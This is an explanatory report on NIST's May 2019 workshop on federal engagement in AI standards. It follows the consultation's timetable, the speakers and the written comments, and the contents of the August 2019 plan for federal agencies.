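# The NIST Workshop on Federal Engagement in AI Standards (May 30, 2019) and the Plan That Followed

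## The executive order and the consultation it set off

The Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards Workshop was a one-day public meeting on how US government agencies should take part in writing technical standards for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, held it on May 30, 2019 at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. More than 400 people attended in person or by webcast. NIST used the workshop to help prepare a plan that President Donald Trump had ordered in February and that was due by August 10. The finished plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), lists the workshop as one source of input, along with a published request for written comments, talks with other agencies and a round of review on a draft.

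NIST expected the workshop to produce an annotated outline of the plan, according to the event's web page, *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards Workshop* (2019). NIST staff would then turn the outline into a draft for the public and the agencies to review.

### What a technical standard is

NIST took the plan's definition of a standard from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary from two international standards bodies. Under the guide, a standard is a document that people have agreed on by consensus and that a recognized body has approved. It sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics that many people can use again and again. This definition excludes physical references, such as the official size of a gallon, and a company's private rulebook.

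NIST often gives the example of fire hoses. When a fire spread through Baltimore in 1904, fire companies came from New York, Philadelphia and other cities with plenty of men and water, but most of their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. The fire burned for 30 hours and destroyed 1,500 buildings. NIST, then under an earlier name, counted more than 600 variations in hose fittings across the country and worked with the National Fire Protection Association on a national standard for hydrant connections. Like any voluntary standard, it was binding only where a law, rule or contract adopted it, and many cities ignored it. In a NIST report, Seck and Evans (2004) found that a century after the fire, 18 of the 48 most populous US cities had installed hydrants that met the standard.

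An AI standard might define a vocabulary, a data format or a method of testing. It might be horizontal, applying across sectors, or vertical, applying to one sector such as health care. NIST borrowed an example from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. If the law requires transparency when a court uses an algorithm to help make decisions, nobody can easily check whether a particular system complies until someone has defined transparency and how to measure it.

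NIST described two ways to mistime a standard. If a committee writes it before enough people understand the technology well, the standard may not suit its purpose and may hinder better designs. If the committee writes it too late, companies have already built their infrastructure around something else, and the dominant firms have little reason to switch. The hydrant standard seems to have come too late, since cities had already installed their own fittings. In 2019 the main risk for AI was writing standards too early, at least for what NIST calls trustworthiness, which covers properties such as accuracy, reliability, security and explainability. NIST wrote in the plan that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited.

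### Who writes standards in the United States

Private bodies write most standards. A standards developing organization (SDO), such as the engineers' association IEEE or the materials and product body ASTM, gathers companies, experts and users in committees that work on a text until they broadly agree. Federal agencies take part by telling the committees what government needs and lending them technical staff. They later cite the finished standards in regulations and purchasing contracts.

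Congress made this practice law in the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. Under section 12(d), agencies "shall use" standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency that finds this unlawful or impractical may use other standards, but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The duty to help write standards is weaker. It applies only where taking part is in the public interest and fits the agency's mission, authority, priorities and budget. An agency short of money or staff can therefore stay away from a committee without breaking the law.

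The detailed instructions are in Circular A-119, which OMB (2016) revised three years before the workshop. A body counts as a voluntary consensus body if its process has five features:

- openness to interested parties
- balance, so that no single interest dominates
- due process, including time to review drafts and a fair way of resolving conflicting views
- a route for appeals on procedure
- consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement and not necessarily unanimity

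OMB also gave agencies wide discretion by defining "impractical" to cover standards that would serve an agency's needs poorly or impose more burdens than an alternative. It excluded "institutional codes of ethics" from its definition of a standard, so a company's statement of AI principles does not count as one.

Agencies seem to follow the policy, though the evidence comes from the agencies themselves. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) draws on reports from 23 agencies for fiscal year 2024 and counts 83 cases in which an agency still used a government standard in place of a voluntary one. The count omits the Department of Defense and NASA, which report differently, and agencies need not list a government standard where no similar voluntary one exists. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has its own rules for bunk beds because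 it wanted to protect children from entrapment better than ASTM's standard did. In the same fiscal year, its staff also supported or took part in work on voluntary standards for 88 products, product areas or hazards.

Other governments manage standards development centrally. NIST wrote in the plan that some of them use standards to support domestic industry, sometimes at the expense of an open market, and that this "merits special attention". NIST did not name any country in that passage.

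Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, when American industry had eight different "authoritative" values for the gallon. It took its present name in 1988. Its laboratories do measurement research, its staff sit on standards committees, and it helps other agencies follow Circular A-119. NIST describes itself in its press releases as a "nonregulatory agency", and it cannot order a company to meet a standard for AI or anything else.

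### What the order asked for

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. The order mentions standards in three places.

Section 1 states a policy with five principles. One is that the United States must "drive development of appropriate technical standards" and make it easier to test and deploy AI safely, so that new industries can form and existing ones can adopt the technology. Another is that the country must foster public trust in AI and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values in its use.

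In section 2(d), Trump made this an objective for agencies. They were to ensure that technical standards minimize vulnerability to attack by malicious actors and reflect federal priorities for innovation, public trust and confidence. They were also to develop international standards that promote and protect those priorities.

The verbs "drive" and "ensure" fit awkwardly with the system that Congress and OMB had set up. An agency on an SDO committee is one participant among many, in a process whose rules exist partly to stop any single interest from dominating. It can argue for a provision and supply supporting research, but it cannot ensure the result. Section 6(d), which assigns the plan, keeps the existing system by requiring the plan to be "consistent with OMB Circular A–119".

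Under that section, the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, had 180 days to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing technical standards and related tools for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. Related tools, or standards-related tools, are things like data sets, benchmarks and testbeds that help people write, apply or check standards. The plan had to include:

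- the federal government's priority needs for standardization in the development and deployment of AI systems
- the standards bodies in which agencies should seek membership, with the goal of establishing or supporting US technical leadership roles
- the opportunities for, and challenges to, US leadership in AI standardization

NIST also had to consult the private sector, academia, non-governmental groups and others "as appropriate". NIST chose to hold a workshop, which the order did not mention. The order also provided no money, since agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

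NIST's task was to advise agencies on how to take part in standards work where other people, for the most part, write the standards. Trump had given the question of regulation to OMB, which section 6(a) required to write a separate memorandum on it for all agencies. Nextgov's *Want to Weigh In on the Government’s AI Standards?* (2019) overstated NIST's assignment when it described the coming guidance as one of the government's first and most significant steps toward placing guardrails on AI.

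### The timetable

| Date in 2019 | Step | Days left to August 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 11 | Trump signs the order | 180 |
| May 1 | NIST publishes its request for information | 101 |
| May 24 | Date of NIST's draft outline of the plan | 78 |
| May 30 | Workshop | 72 |
| June 10 | Written comments close, after an extension from May 31 | 61 |
| July 2 | NIST releases the draft plan | 39 |
| July 19 | Comments on the draft close | 22 |
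| August 9 | NIST submits the plan | 1 |

NIST made no formal request to the public in the first 79 days. It then issued *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), a request for information (RFI), which asks for written comments before an agency decides something. The RFI had 18 questions in three groups. Questions 1 to 8 were about the state of the field: which AI standards and tools existed, who was developing more, whether they were arriving in time, whether sectors would get their own (vertical) standards or rely on shared (horizontal) ones, and what people still needed for trustworthiness. Questions 9 to 12 were about American leadership, including where the country led and where it lagged. Questions 13 to 18 were about the government itself: what agencies needed that others did not, how deeply they should get involved, how they should choose between vertical and horizontal work, and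 what they could do to get standards used.

In Question 16, the most open of these, NIST asked whether the government's current approach, with its emphasis on private sector leadership, was adequate. But NIST had already said in the same notice that the plan would be consistent with Circular A-119, so a respondent who answered "no" could hope for little more than minor changes. Trump had asked which standards bodies agencies should join. NIST did not ask this directly in any of the 18 questions, although in two of them it invited respondents to name the organizations working on AI. To make the RFI easier to answer, NIST let respondents define "standards" however they liked if they made their meaning clear, but this made the responses harder to compare.

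NIST's *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019) is one page long. It is dated May 24, the Friday before Memorial Day weekend, which left people two full working days to read it before the workshop. Its recommendations section is divided between the government and the AI community but contains no recommendations.

The comment period was originally due to end on May 31, the day after the workshop. Several parties asked for more time, and NIST extended the deadline to June 10. Its second *Artificial Intelligence Standards* notice (2019), which announced the change, did not appear in the Federal Register until June 4, after the original deadline had passed. Nextgov reported that week that 35 comments had come in. The final count was 97, so roughly three-fifths of the comments arrived after the workshop in Gaithersburg.

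The schedule from there was tight. In *NIST AI Activities*, a set of slides, Romine (2019), the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, counted "67 days till deadline" on June 4. Romine planned to send a draft to federal agencies on June 19, 20 days after the workshop and nine days after the RFI closed. He planned to release the public draft on July 1 and send the final text for clearance on July 30. NIST released the public draft on July 2 and gave people until July 19 to respond. More than 40 organizations sent comments. If Romine's date for clearance held, NIST had 11 days to work through their comments.

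NIST submitted the plan on Friday, August 9, the last working day before the Saturday deadline. Accounts of its release differ slightly. MeriTalk's *NIST Meets Deadline on AI Plan* gives the date as August 10, while NIST announced the plan on August 12 in *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. The workshop took place 72 days before the deadline, but its discussion had only 33 days to shape the plan's four broad recommendations, which were already in the July 2 draft.

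## The workshop day and the written comments

The workshop ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. In both the morning and the afternoon, a panel spoke, the audience split into groups to discuss a question, and everyone met again to hear what the groups had said. NIST (2019) printed the final agenda in an appendix to the plan.

| Time | Session | Speakers or question |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Welcome | Elham Tabassi, acting chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory |
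| 9:20 | Opening remarks | Walter Copan, director of NIST |
| 9:30 | Panel: "What's Next in Standards Setting for AI" | Jason Matusow (Microsoft), Lynne Parker (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy), Anthony Robbins (Nvidia); moderator Joshua New (Center for Data Innovation) |
| 11:00 | Breakout groups | What's out there already? What's in the works? |
| 12:00 | Plenary | Reports from the groups |
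| 2:00 | Panel: "What AI Standards are Needed by Federal Government Agencies?" | Rob High (IBM), Timothy Klein (Department of Transportation), Bakul Patel (Food and Drug Administration), Jon White (Department of Health and Human Services); moderator Dan Chenok (IBM) |
| 3:05 | Breakout groups | How should the federal government engage? |
| 4:15 | Plenary | Reports from the groups |

Companies and federal agencies held almost every seat on the two panels. No panelist represented a university, an SDO or a civil rights group, although universities and SDOs had people in the audience. Two of the three agency officials on the afternoon panel worked on health and the third on transportation, though NIST had advertised the panel as a sample of agencies' "widely varying needs", from research to national security.

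Five days after the workshop, Romine reported 217 attendees from more than 100 entities. The plan gives a total of more than 400, with about 215 people in the room and 210 on the webcast, so Romine seems to have counted only the people in the building. Romine also reported six breakout sessions, while the agenda lists two. He was probably counting the six color-coded groups to which NIST had assigned rooms in a draft agenda.

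The 217 people were divided into six groups of about 36. Each session lasted 55 minutes, or about a minute and a half per person. The groups could raise topics in that time but could hardly have worked through a plan line by line.

### What the speakers argued

Copan opened with the principles on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted that month with American support. A week after the workshop, a joint comment to NIST from the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) quoted one of these principles, which asks that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". An engineer cannot test for that without a measurable definition of "unreasonable". Copan wanted standards that would "translate these aspirational principles into actionable and measurable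 solutions", according to Nextgov's *Developing Standards For AI Won’t Go Like Past Technologies*, the fullest press account of the morning.

Copan also presented standards as a response to public unease, saying, "We're living in an environment where there's concern." Edwards (2019) took the remarks from Federal News Network in *NIST Holds Workshop for AI Standards Development Effort; Walter Copan Quoted*.

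The Center for Data Innovation organized the panel that followed. New (2019) wrote in the announcement, *What's Next in Standards Setting for AI?*, that skeptics saw AI as the Wild West, but "the truth" was that industry and government were already moving to establish robust standards. New asked whether this work would satisfy the skeptics and what American leadership in it would look like.

On the question of leadership, Parker said American companies had dominated earlier standards work because they produced most of the inventions and so supplied most of the participants. She did not think the country could assume this would continue. She wanted to keep the open, voluntary, consensus-driven process but to be "more intentionally proactive" in promoting it, so that American ideas would have "an equal footing". This is a more modest aim than that of the executive order, in which Trump told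 agencies to "ensure" that standards reflect federal priorities.

Matusow agreed that things had changed, but he did not agree that other nations would beat the United States by standardizing first. He expected influence to depend on what engineers contributed to the committees.

Matusow also warned against expecting too much of standards on ethics. He said most engineers have not studied ethical theories such as deontology or utilitarianism. They can build statistical models to track bias in how people collect and categorize data, he said, but the question of what is fair has to start with trained ethicists. He argued that one standard could not settle that question for the world, because people in France, Saudi Arabia and Australia have different views of ethics. A standard that exported a single ethic would "get ignored by everybody". He preferred standards for good engineering practice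 that people anywhere could use to apply strong ethics. IEEE already had a project of roughly this kind, P7000, on a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design.

Nextgov summarized Parker's goal as infusing American principles into the international discussions, which seems to be what Matusow advised against. The two views are compatible if the principles concern procedure, such as openness and transparency, as most of Parker's quoted remarks do. But the executive order also refers to protecting "American values" in the use of AI, and a committee with French and Saudi members would find those values harder to adopt.

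### The breakout groups

The best account of the group discussions comes from one attendee, who wrote NISO's *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) for the National Information Standards Organization, an SDO that works mainly for libraries and publishers. NIST gave the morning panel and groups a model that divides the making and use of an AI system into six stages:

1. data collection and processing
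2. model
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. decision or prediction

NIST asked whether the model helped in thinking about standards and where different types of standards might fit into it. For example, a standard for describing data sets would belong at the first stage, and a rule on when a person must review a system's output would belong at the last.

The attendee found three themes most fruitful, and the groups agreed most on one of them, ethics. They strongly wanted agencies to develop ethical standards and tie them to technical ones, so that technical details would not undermine the ethics. But US policy mostly leaves writing standards to private bodies, and Matusow had just called ethics unsuitable for a single standard.

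The second theme was human oversight. Systems might be able to verify their own compliance with some technical standards, but other standards, especially those that concern outcomes, would require people to oversee and correct the systems. The groups also debated what counts as a standard. Suggestions ranged from metadata formats to measurements of bias in decisions to licensing people or algorithms as arbiters of "fairness". NIST had left the word's meaning just as open in the RFI.

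NISO's account has limits, because the attendee chose the themes by personal interest and ended by recommending NISO's own expertise for the early stages of the model. But the attendee also observed that the panelists all spoke of balancing standards against innovation, in keeping with a political climate of "low-to-no regulation", and that the conversation became more detailed only when the mixed groups met. A more official account might have omitted this.

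The sources found for this report say little about the afternoon. According to ITIF's *What's Next in Standards Setting for AI?* (2019), C-SPAN aired the morning panel, and NIST promised to post captions by June 11. Two searches for the C-SPAN recording failed, and neither the captions nor any notes on the afternoon panel turned up. Romine wrote that participants "discussed and annotated" the draft outline, but did not reproduce any annotations. This gap is serious because Trump had asked for the government's priority needs, and agencies were to describe theirs during the afternoon panel.

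### Who wrote to NIST

The written comments are a much better record. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* has 97 entries, each with the date it arrived. Each entry is a document, so one organization can have several, and the Software & Information Industry Association has three. Companies and their trade associations sent roughly half of the comments. Forty of the 97 arrived on June 10, the last day.

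All four private organizations with seats on the panels also submitted written comments. For several groups without a seat, such as the American Medical Association and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a written comment was the more promising way to be heard.

### Whether the market would ask for safety standards

Companies adopt voluntary standards when they expect a benefit: customers may demand them, or they may improve a company's reputation or protect it in court. In their joint comment, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for the Governance of AI and two researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that these incentives are strongest for standards that affect buying and selling. Fundamental research on AI safety, such as how to specify what a system should do, oversee it and make it robust, often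 comes before there is anything to sell. The commenters concluded that the demand NIST could observe from companies understated the need, which would go unmet without more government involvement.

This standard argument about market failure is plausible here, but the groups did not try to measure the shortfall. They supported the claim about fundamental research by citing *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 technical report by Peter Cihon of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They also cited it for the claim that international standards can build global trust in AI and so reduce long-term dangers. Cihon was also a contact for the joint comment, so the report is not independent support.

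The groups offered five ideas for standards:

- **Robustness certificates.** Machine learning models are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. A certificate would show that developers had trained a model to withstand such inputs, including hostile ones, and had tested it with methods that give guarantees.
- **Levels of explainability.** A scale would record who can understand an explanation (an end user, any trained researcher or only the developer), how complete it is, and whether it describes what the algorithm did or rationalizes the result afterwards.
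- **Explanations in the user's vocabulary.** A shared system of terms would let a model's behavior be explained in the language of finance or medicine.
- **A process for safe development.** Researchers would complete a checklist on specification, robustness and assurance before implementing a system, or follow stricter practices for riskier projects.
- **Machine-readable declarations.** A mapping service would have to declare, for instance, if sponsors influenced its routes. Developers could also declare which side effects they had considered.

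The process for safe development follows most directly from the argument about markets, since it would apply to research as well as to finished products. A hurried reader at NIST could have missed it, because the groups listed the vocabulary idea twice in the summary at the top of their comment and left out the development process.

They also proposed a National Testbed for AI within NIST that would combine expertise from its robotics, privacy, cybersecurity and other programs, and give academics and companies data sets and computing power for research on measurement and standards. OpenAI (2019) separately proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" with a computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a set of software tests open to everyone. One kind of test would put a simulated agent in a hazardous virtual world and measure whether it could learn its task without causing harm.

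OpenAI said a testbed had to come before a standard because technical experts did not yet agree on what would count as assurance that a system was safe. It also expected that developers would have to apply many safety techniques during training, so inspecting finished products would be too late. Its most unusual request was for a standard on forecasting AI progress. A proper forecast would name an unambiguous event, a probability and a deadline. Forecasters would build a track record under a scoring rule such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this score can be written as (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

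A testbed makes safety research cheaper but does not give companies a reason to follow the resulting standards. To create that incentive, the joint commenters suggested that the government use the plan to signal that future government contracts would require the standards. As a customer, the government would then supply some of the missing demand. The commenters called the existing law and Circular A-119 "adequate" and did not ask for a new system. They also warned that standards could burden small firms, enrich the holders of essential patents and become an informal shield against liability, and they asked the government to prepare for these effects.

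### Fixed objectives and unpublished risks

Berkeley's Center for Human Compatible AI objected to the way nearly everyone builds AI, which it called the "standard model". People give a system an objective, such as winning a game or minimizing errors, and the system optimizes it, but people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. The center's example was social media software that learned to maximize clicks and, in the center's view, seriously harmed society. It expected the consequences to grow as machines became more capable.

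The center's alternative is an "assistance game", a mathematical model with a human and a machine. The machine's payoff is defined as the human's, but the machine starts out uncertain what that payoff is. If the human reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that carrying on would be bad for the human, which gives the machine a reason to allow the shutdown. A machine that is certain of its objective has no such reason. The center described the ordinary approach as the extreme case in which the machine's initial knowledge of the payoff is perfect.

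This was not ready to become a standard. The center was still extending the theory to several people, several machines and human error. Its nearer-term proposals were more practical:

- Companies should publish an account of a system's possible harmful side effects when they deploy it, and researchers should discuss risks in their grant proposals. The National Science Foundation required a statement of "broader impacts", but only of benefits.
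- Companies with enough American users should pay an outside auditor to study the effects of their software on those users. In the center's illustration, studies would last from one month to ten years and look at addiction, memory, attention and social skills.
- Companies and universities should have committees to decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish, much as universities have committees for experiments on people. The center praised OpenAI for withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 that year, while noting criticism of the details.

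Several of these are closer to regulation than to voluntary standards. The center wrote that companies "should be required" to publish side effects and commission studies, but NIST had no power to require either. NIST could have encouraged an SDO to define what a good side-effects statement contains, which would have been useful even without a mandate.

### How soon, and who should lead

The Center for Data Innovation (2019) thought policymakers were already too interested in oversight. In its comment, sent 20 days before it ran the morning panel, it argued that rules written without enough technical understanding would be "arbitrary and ineffective". It wanted NIST to put technical standards first so that any later oversight would have a scientific basis.

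This is a good objection to a rule requiring a system to be "fair" when nobody can measure fairness. It has less force against the Berkeley proposals, since a duty to study a product's effects on users is a way to get the missing science. The joint commenters and OpenAI also wanted research first. They differed from the Center for Data Innovation mainly in thinking the government would have to fund much of it.

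The Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives, also warned against "premature standards setting" and wanted NIST to build on industry's tools and definitions. The Information Technology Industry Council's *ITI Response to NIST-2019-0001 on Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) likewise put industry in the lead on technology, with the government as an active participant and a large customer.

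The Business Roundtable also argued that standards should differ by sector because trustworthiness and fairness do. The joint commenters wanted agencies to prioritize horizontal standards for safety, transparency, security and accuracy, and the Berkeley center wanted its proposals to apply to every sector. Both positions have merit, since a diagnosis requires a lower error rate than a film recommendation, but a hospital and a bank can use the same method to test whether a model fails on unfamiliar data. The Business Roundtable itself asked NIST for definitions flexible enough to cover many uses.

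The groups disagreed far less about international standards. All of them explicitly urged American participation in or promotion of such standards, except the Information Technology Industry Council, which emphasized industry-led international standards. The Center for Data Innovation gave the most combative reason. It recalled that in 2003 China had mandated a wireless encryption standard, WAPI, incompatible with other countries' standards, and it feared that China would now use its growing role in international bodies to disadvantage foreign firms.

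The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a civil liberties group, challenged private leadership most directly. It suggested that NIST run open standard-setting processes itself, because these could include more interests than industry-led ones. It also wanted anyone to be able to read the standards that the government supports, and cited IEEE's draft standard on transparency as one to which it expected access to be restricted.

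Much of its comment was about documents and tests that already existed in some form. "Datasheets" would record where a data set came from, its known biases and its proper uses, and "model cards" would do something similar for models. Auditors would then check systems in use. The American Civil Liberties Union had shown that this was possible even without seeing a system's code. It used Amazon's face recognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and the software produced 28 false matches. Testing for racial discrimination is harder, since a company that does not collect data on race has to infer race, often inaccurately. The group asked NIST to help develop methods for this.

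It also responded to the fear of premature rules by noting that many of the rules were decades old. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons, and citing a failing score is not enough. The lender Discover was about to use machine learning to assess personal loans, with signals such as whether an applicant called from a landline. Regulators would have to apply the existing law to such systems even without an agreed standard for explaining them.

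## What the August 2019 plan says

The plan first surveys AI standards, then advises agencies on which standards efforts to join, and ends with four recommendations. Appendices take up nearly half of its pages. NIST had written most of the text by July 2, but it rewrote several important passages after reading that month's comments.

### The nine areas of focus

NIST sorted AI standards into nine areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. According to a table in the plan, SDOs were developing standards in all nine areas, and approved standards were already available in every area except trustworthiness.

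NIST used the label "available" generously, applying it wherever an SDO had approved some relevant standard, even one written for another technology. Its example for risk management was an information security standard. In the text around the table, NIST wrote that safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness were in their "formative stages" and would especially benefit from research. The joint committee on AI that ISO and its partner body IEC had set up in 2017 had published three documents, all about big data, and was still working on AI terminology, bias and the robustness of neural networks.

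In a comment on the July draft, Clouse (2019) worried that the label would make further work look like a low priority and suggested "Related Standards Available?" instead. NIST kept the label and explained in a footnote that the available standards were subject to revision.

The plan lists standards for ethics, governance and privacy in a separate table. NIST called these standards "additional" in July and "non-technical" in August. It explained that technical standards cannot address every societal and ethical issue, while non-technical ones can inform policy and human decisions. It also wrote that specialists trained in law and ethics should consider these issues.

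Both changes seem to come from Microsoft (2019). In its comment on the draft, Microsoft separated engineering practices for responsible AI from standards on social and ethical questions, which different countries, legal systems and groups were developing differently. It warned that engineering standards could overreach, and asked that "those specialists trained in law and ethics" deal with the rest. NIST's wording is almost identical. NIST also followed Microsoft's request to mark governance standards as available.

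The division between the two tables is unclear. Privacy is in the non-technical table, but NIST also counted data privacy under its technical area for data. NIST's example of an ethics standard, IEEE's P7000, is a process for system designers. Engineers may be the wrong people to decide what is ethical, but they can write a standard on when a design team has to raise ethical questions.

The survey also covers eight kinds of standards-related tools, including metrics and auditing tools. NIST cited its own Text Retrieval Conference as one example. The conference has given research groups shared data for testing search methods since 1992, and more than 250 groups had taken part. Microsoft saw a conflict between standard metrics and rapid innovation, because a metric written into a standard stays the same while the technology changes. The plan addresses this mainly through its general advice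 to update standards regularly.

### The changing list of trustworthy properties

NIST never settled on one list of the properties that make an AI system trustworthy.

| Where the list appears | Properties |
|---|---|
| RFI, May | accuracy, transparency, security, privacy, robustness |
| July draft, main list | accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety, privacy |
| July draft, note to the table of standards | accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, security, reliability |
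| Final plan, main list | accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability |
| Final plan, executive summary | accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity, security |

In the July draft, NIST acknowledged that there was "still much discussion" about which properties belonged on the list. It removed that remark in August, although the final plan has two different lists. Some of the differences are probably only in wording. Resiliency replaced robustness, which means nearly the same thing, and NIST still asked for metrics on "reliability, robustness and other trustworthy attributes". The removal of privacy matters more, because agencies that use the lists to decide what to measure might leave it out.

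Several commenters brought up fairness. In a second joint comment, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) proposed adding "fairness and accountability" to the main list. NIST added accountability but not fairness. IBM (2019) wanted fairness covered whenever someone documents how an AI system is used. Day, Ashlock and Bowmaster, who reviewed the draft with colleagues at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, pointed out that the word "fairness" appeared only once. In the final plan, it appears in the entry for an IBM software toolkit but not in any of the lists. NIST may have meant "objectivity" to cover fairness, but it did not define the term, and an objective rule can still be unfair. For example, a lender could apply one rule consistently to everybody and still turn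 down one group far more often than another.

### How an agency should choose

NIST advised agencies to give priority to standards efforts that are:

- consensus-based, with clear terms for reaching general agreement
- inclusive and accessible, with room for ethicists, economists and lawyers as well as engineers
- multi-path, using new kinds of organizations as well as traditional ones
- open and transparent
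- likely to produce globally relevant standards that do not block trade or lock in particular products

Most of this repeats Circular A-119. The multi-path test is newer, and NIST supported it by quoting IEEE, which had argued that formal standards bodies provide stability, consortia cope with rapid change, and open-source projects bring in the wider community. In July NIST had wanted everyone who wished to take part to be able to do so, "regardless of resources", but it deleted that phrase from the final version. A small charity, for example, may be free to join a committee but unable to spare anyone to attend.

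NIST also listed 11 desirable characteristics of the standards themselves. The list gives an agency little help in choosing among standards, because it includes both applying across sectors and focusing on particular sectors. Day and colleagues objected that this part of the draft described high-level principles and did too little to identify specific areas for priority. Apparently in response, NIST added "specific horizontal or vertical areas for prioritization" to the duties of a future Standards Coordinator, although Trump had asked for the plan itself to include the priority needs.

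An agency that finds a worthwhile effort can engage at one of four levels:

- **Monitoring:** it follows the work.
- **Participating:** it comments and contributes, perhaps as an observer on a committee.
- **Influencing:** it builds relationships with the main players and supplies expertise.
- **Leading:** it convenes a group, edits a standard or serves on an SDO's board.

NIST put the whole process into five steps:

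1. Identify how AI could further the agency's mission.
2. Know the laws, policies and resources on standards.
3. Find out which standards and tools exist and which are missing.
4. Use appropriate standards if they exist.
5. If they do not exist or fall short, help develop them. This means coordinating with other agencies, picking a level of engagement, deciding where to engage and training staff.

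The words "fall short" reflect a change requested in the Information Technology Industry Council's *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019). The council wanted agencies to improve existing standards where possible instead of starting competing ones. The final step only refers agencies back to the definitions of the four levels and doesn't explain how to choose among them. NIST hints at how to choose only in its recommendations, where it stressed the early stage of a project, when a committee decides on scope and leadership.

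NIST praised the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) proposed framework for medical software that changes after approval but did not apply the plan's steps to it. To illustrate the steps, suppose a company sells a program that looks for tumors in scans, and retrains it on new scans after the FDA has approved it. The FDA's mission here is regulation, so it needs to know whether each new version is still safe and effective (step 1). Under federal law and Circular A-119, it should prefer voluntary consensus standards (step 2).

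In the plan's appendix, the FDA would find IEEE projects on the quality of medical data sets and on terms for evaluating AI medical devices, plus a Consumer Technology Association project on trustworthiness in health care (step 3). None of their titles mentions retesting software after it changes. The FDA could use existing standards for matters such as cybersecurity (step 4). It could ask the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, whether it also needs a standard on retesting. The FDA could then influence the IEEE group by lending it a statistician, or lead by offering to edit a new standard on retesting (step 5). It would still need research to work out how to retest the software.

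### The four recommendations

| Recommendation | Main actions | Suggested leads |
|---|---|---|
| Improve agencies' knowledge, leadership and coordination on AI standards | Appoint a Standards Coordinator; reuse existing standards; follow federal standards policy; train staff | A White House subcommittee on machine learning and AI (appointment); OMB (policy); Department of Commerce and Office of Personnel Management (staff) |
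| Promote research on building trustworthiness into standards | Develop metrics and data sets; study how to manage risks | Department of Commerce, National Science Foundation and other research funders |
| Expand public-private partnerships | Join more standards work; open up government data; support benchmarks and testbeds; study how ethics bears on standards | Department of Commerce (benchmarks); National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce (ethics) |
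| Engage internationally | Champion US priorities; share information with like-minded countries; track foreign strategies | Departments of Commerce, State and Justice (sharing and tracking) |

The recommendations break down into 18 actions. NIST suggested lead agencies for ten of them and gave the White House subcommittee the job of appointing the coordinator. It named nobody for the other seven, which include joining more standards work and championing US priorities abroad. Every agency with an interest in AI was to consider contributing to those seven. None of the 18 has a deadline or a budget. On a later summary page, *Plan for Federal AI Standards Engagement*, NIST wrote that the government "will" take these actions, where the plan has "should".

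Some commenters had asked for firmer commitments. In the comments from Day and colleagues, a GSA reviewer found the phrase "grow a cadre" of federal staff ambiguous and proposed spending $100 million on recruitment and retraining. ITI wanted a coordination board with members from all relevant agencies, partly because tight budgets often limit what agencies can contribute. Ferguson (2019), commenting for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, wanted a lead office in each major agency. NIST adopted none of these proposals, but it added a career and promotion path for staff who work on standards. This could be useful, since people may avoid slow committee work that doesn't help their careers.

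NIST also reduced the government's role in some places. In July it had told agencies to "lead" open-source and open-data efforts, but in August it told them to "advance" those efforts. It also changed "lead in" benchmarking to "spur" benchmarking. Microsoft had argued that industry should lead most open-source projects.

### From the outline to the final text

NIST used the questions for the workshop's breakout groups as headings in its May 24 outline, so it evidently meant the groups' answers to fill that part of the plan. By July 2, NIST had turned the question of what standards existed into the tables and an appendix, and the question of how the government should engage into the tests, levels and steps. The outline had also left a place for recommendations to the AI community, but NIST dropped them.

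Little in the plan can be traced to the workshop with confidence. NIST named the workshop as one of several sources for the tables but did not attribute any particular entry or recommendation to it. The plan includes long quotations from the written comments of IEEE and the Center for Data Innovation, but none from a workshop speaker. Even the general credit is uncertain, because in July NIST attributed the examples in its appendices to federal agencies and RFI respondents, and it did not add the workshop until August.

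The one close match in wording is "aspirational principles". Copan spoke at the workshop of turning such principles into measurable solutions, and the July draft has a passage on "aspirational principles and goals". But NIST attributed that point to public input, and since Copan was NIST's director, the agency may already have been using the phrase.

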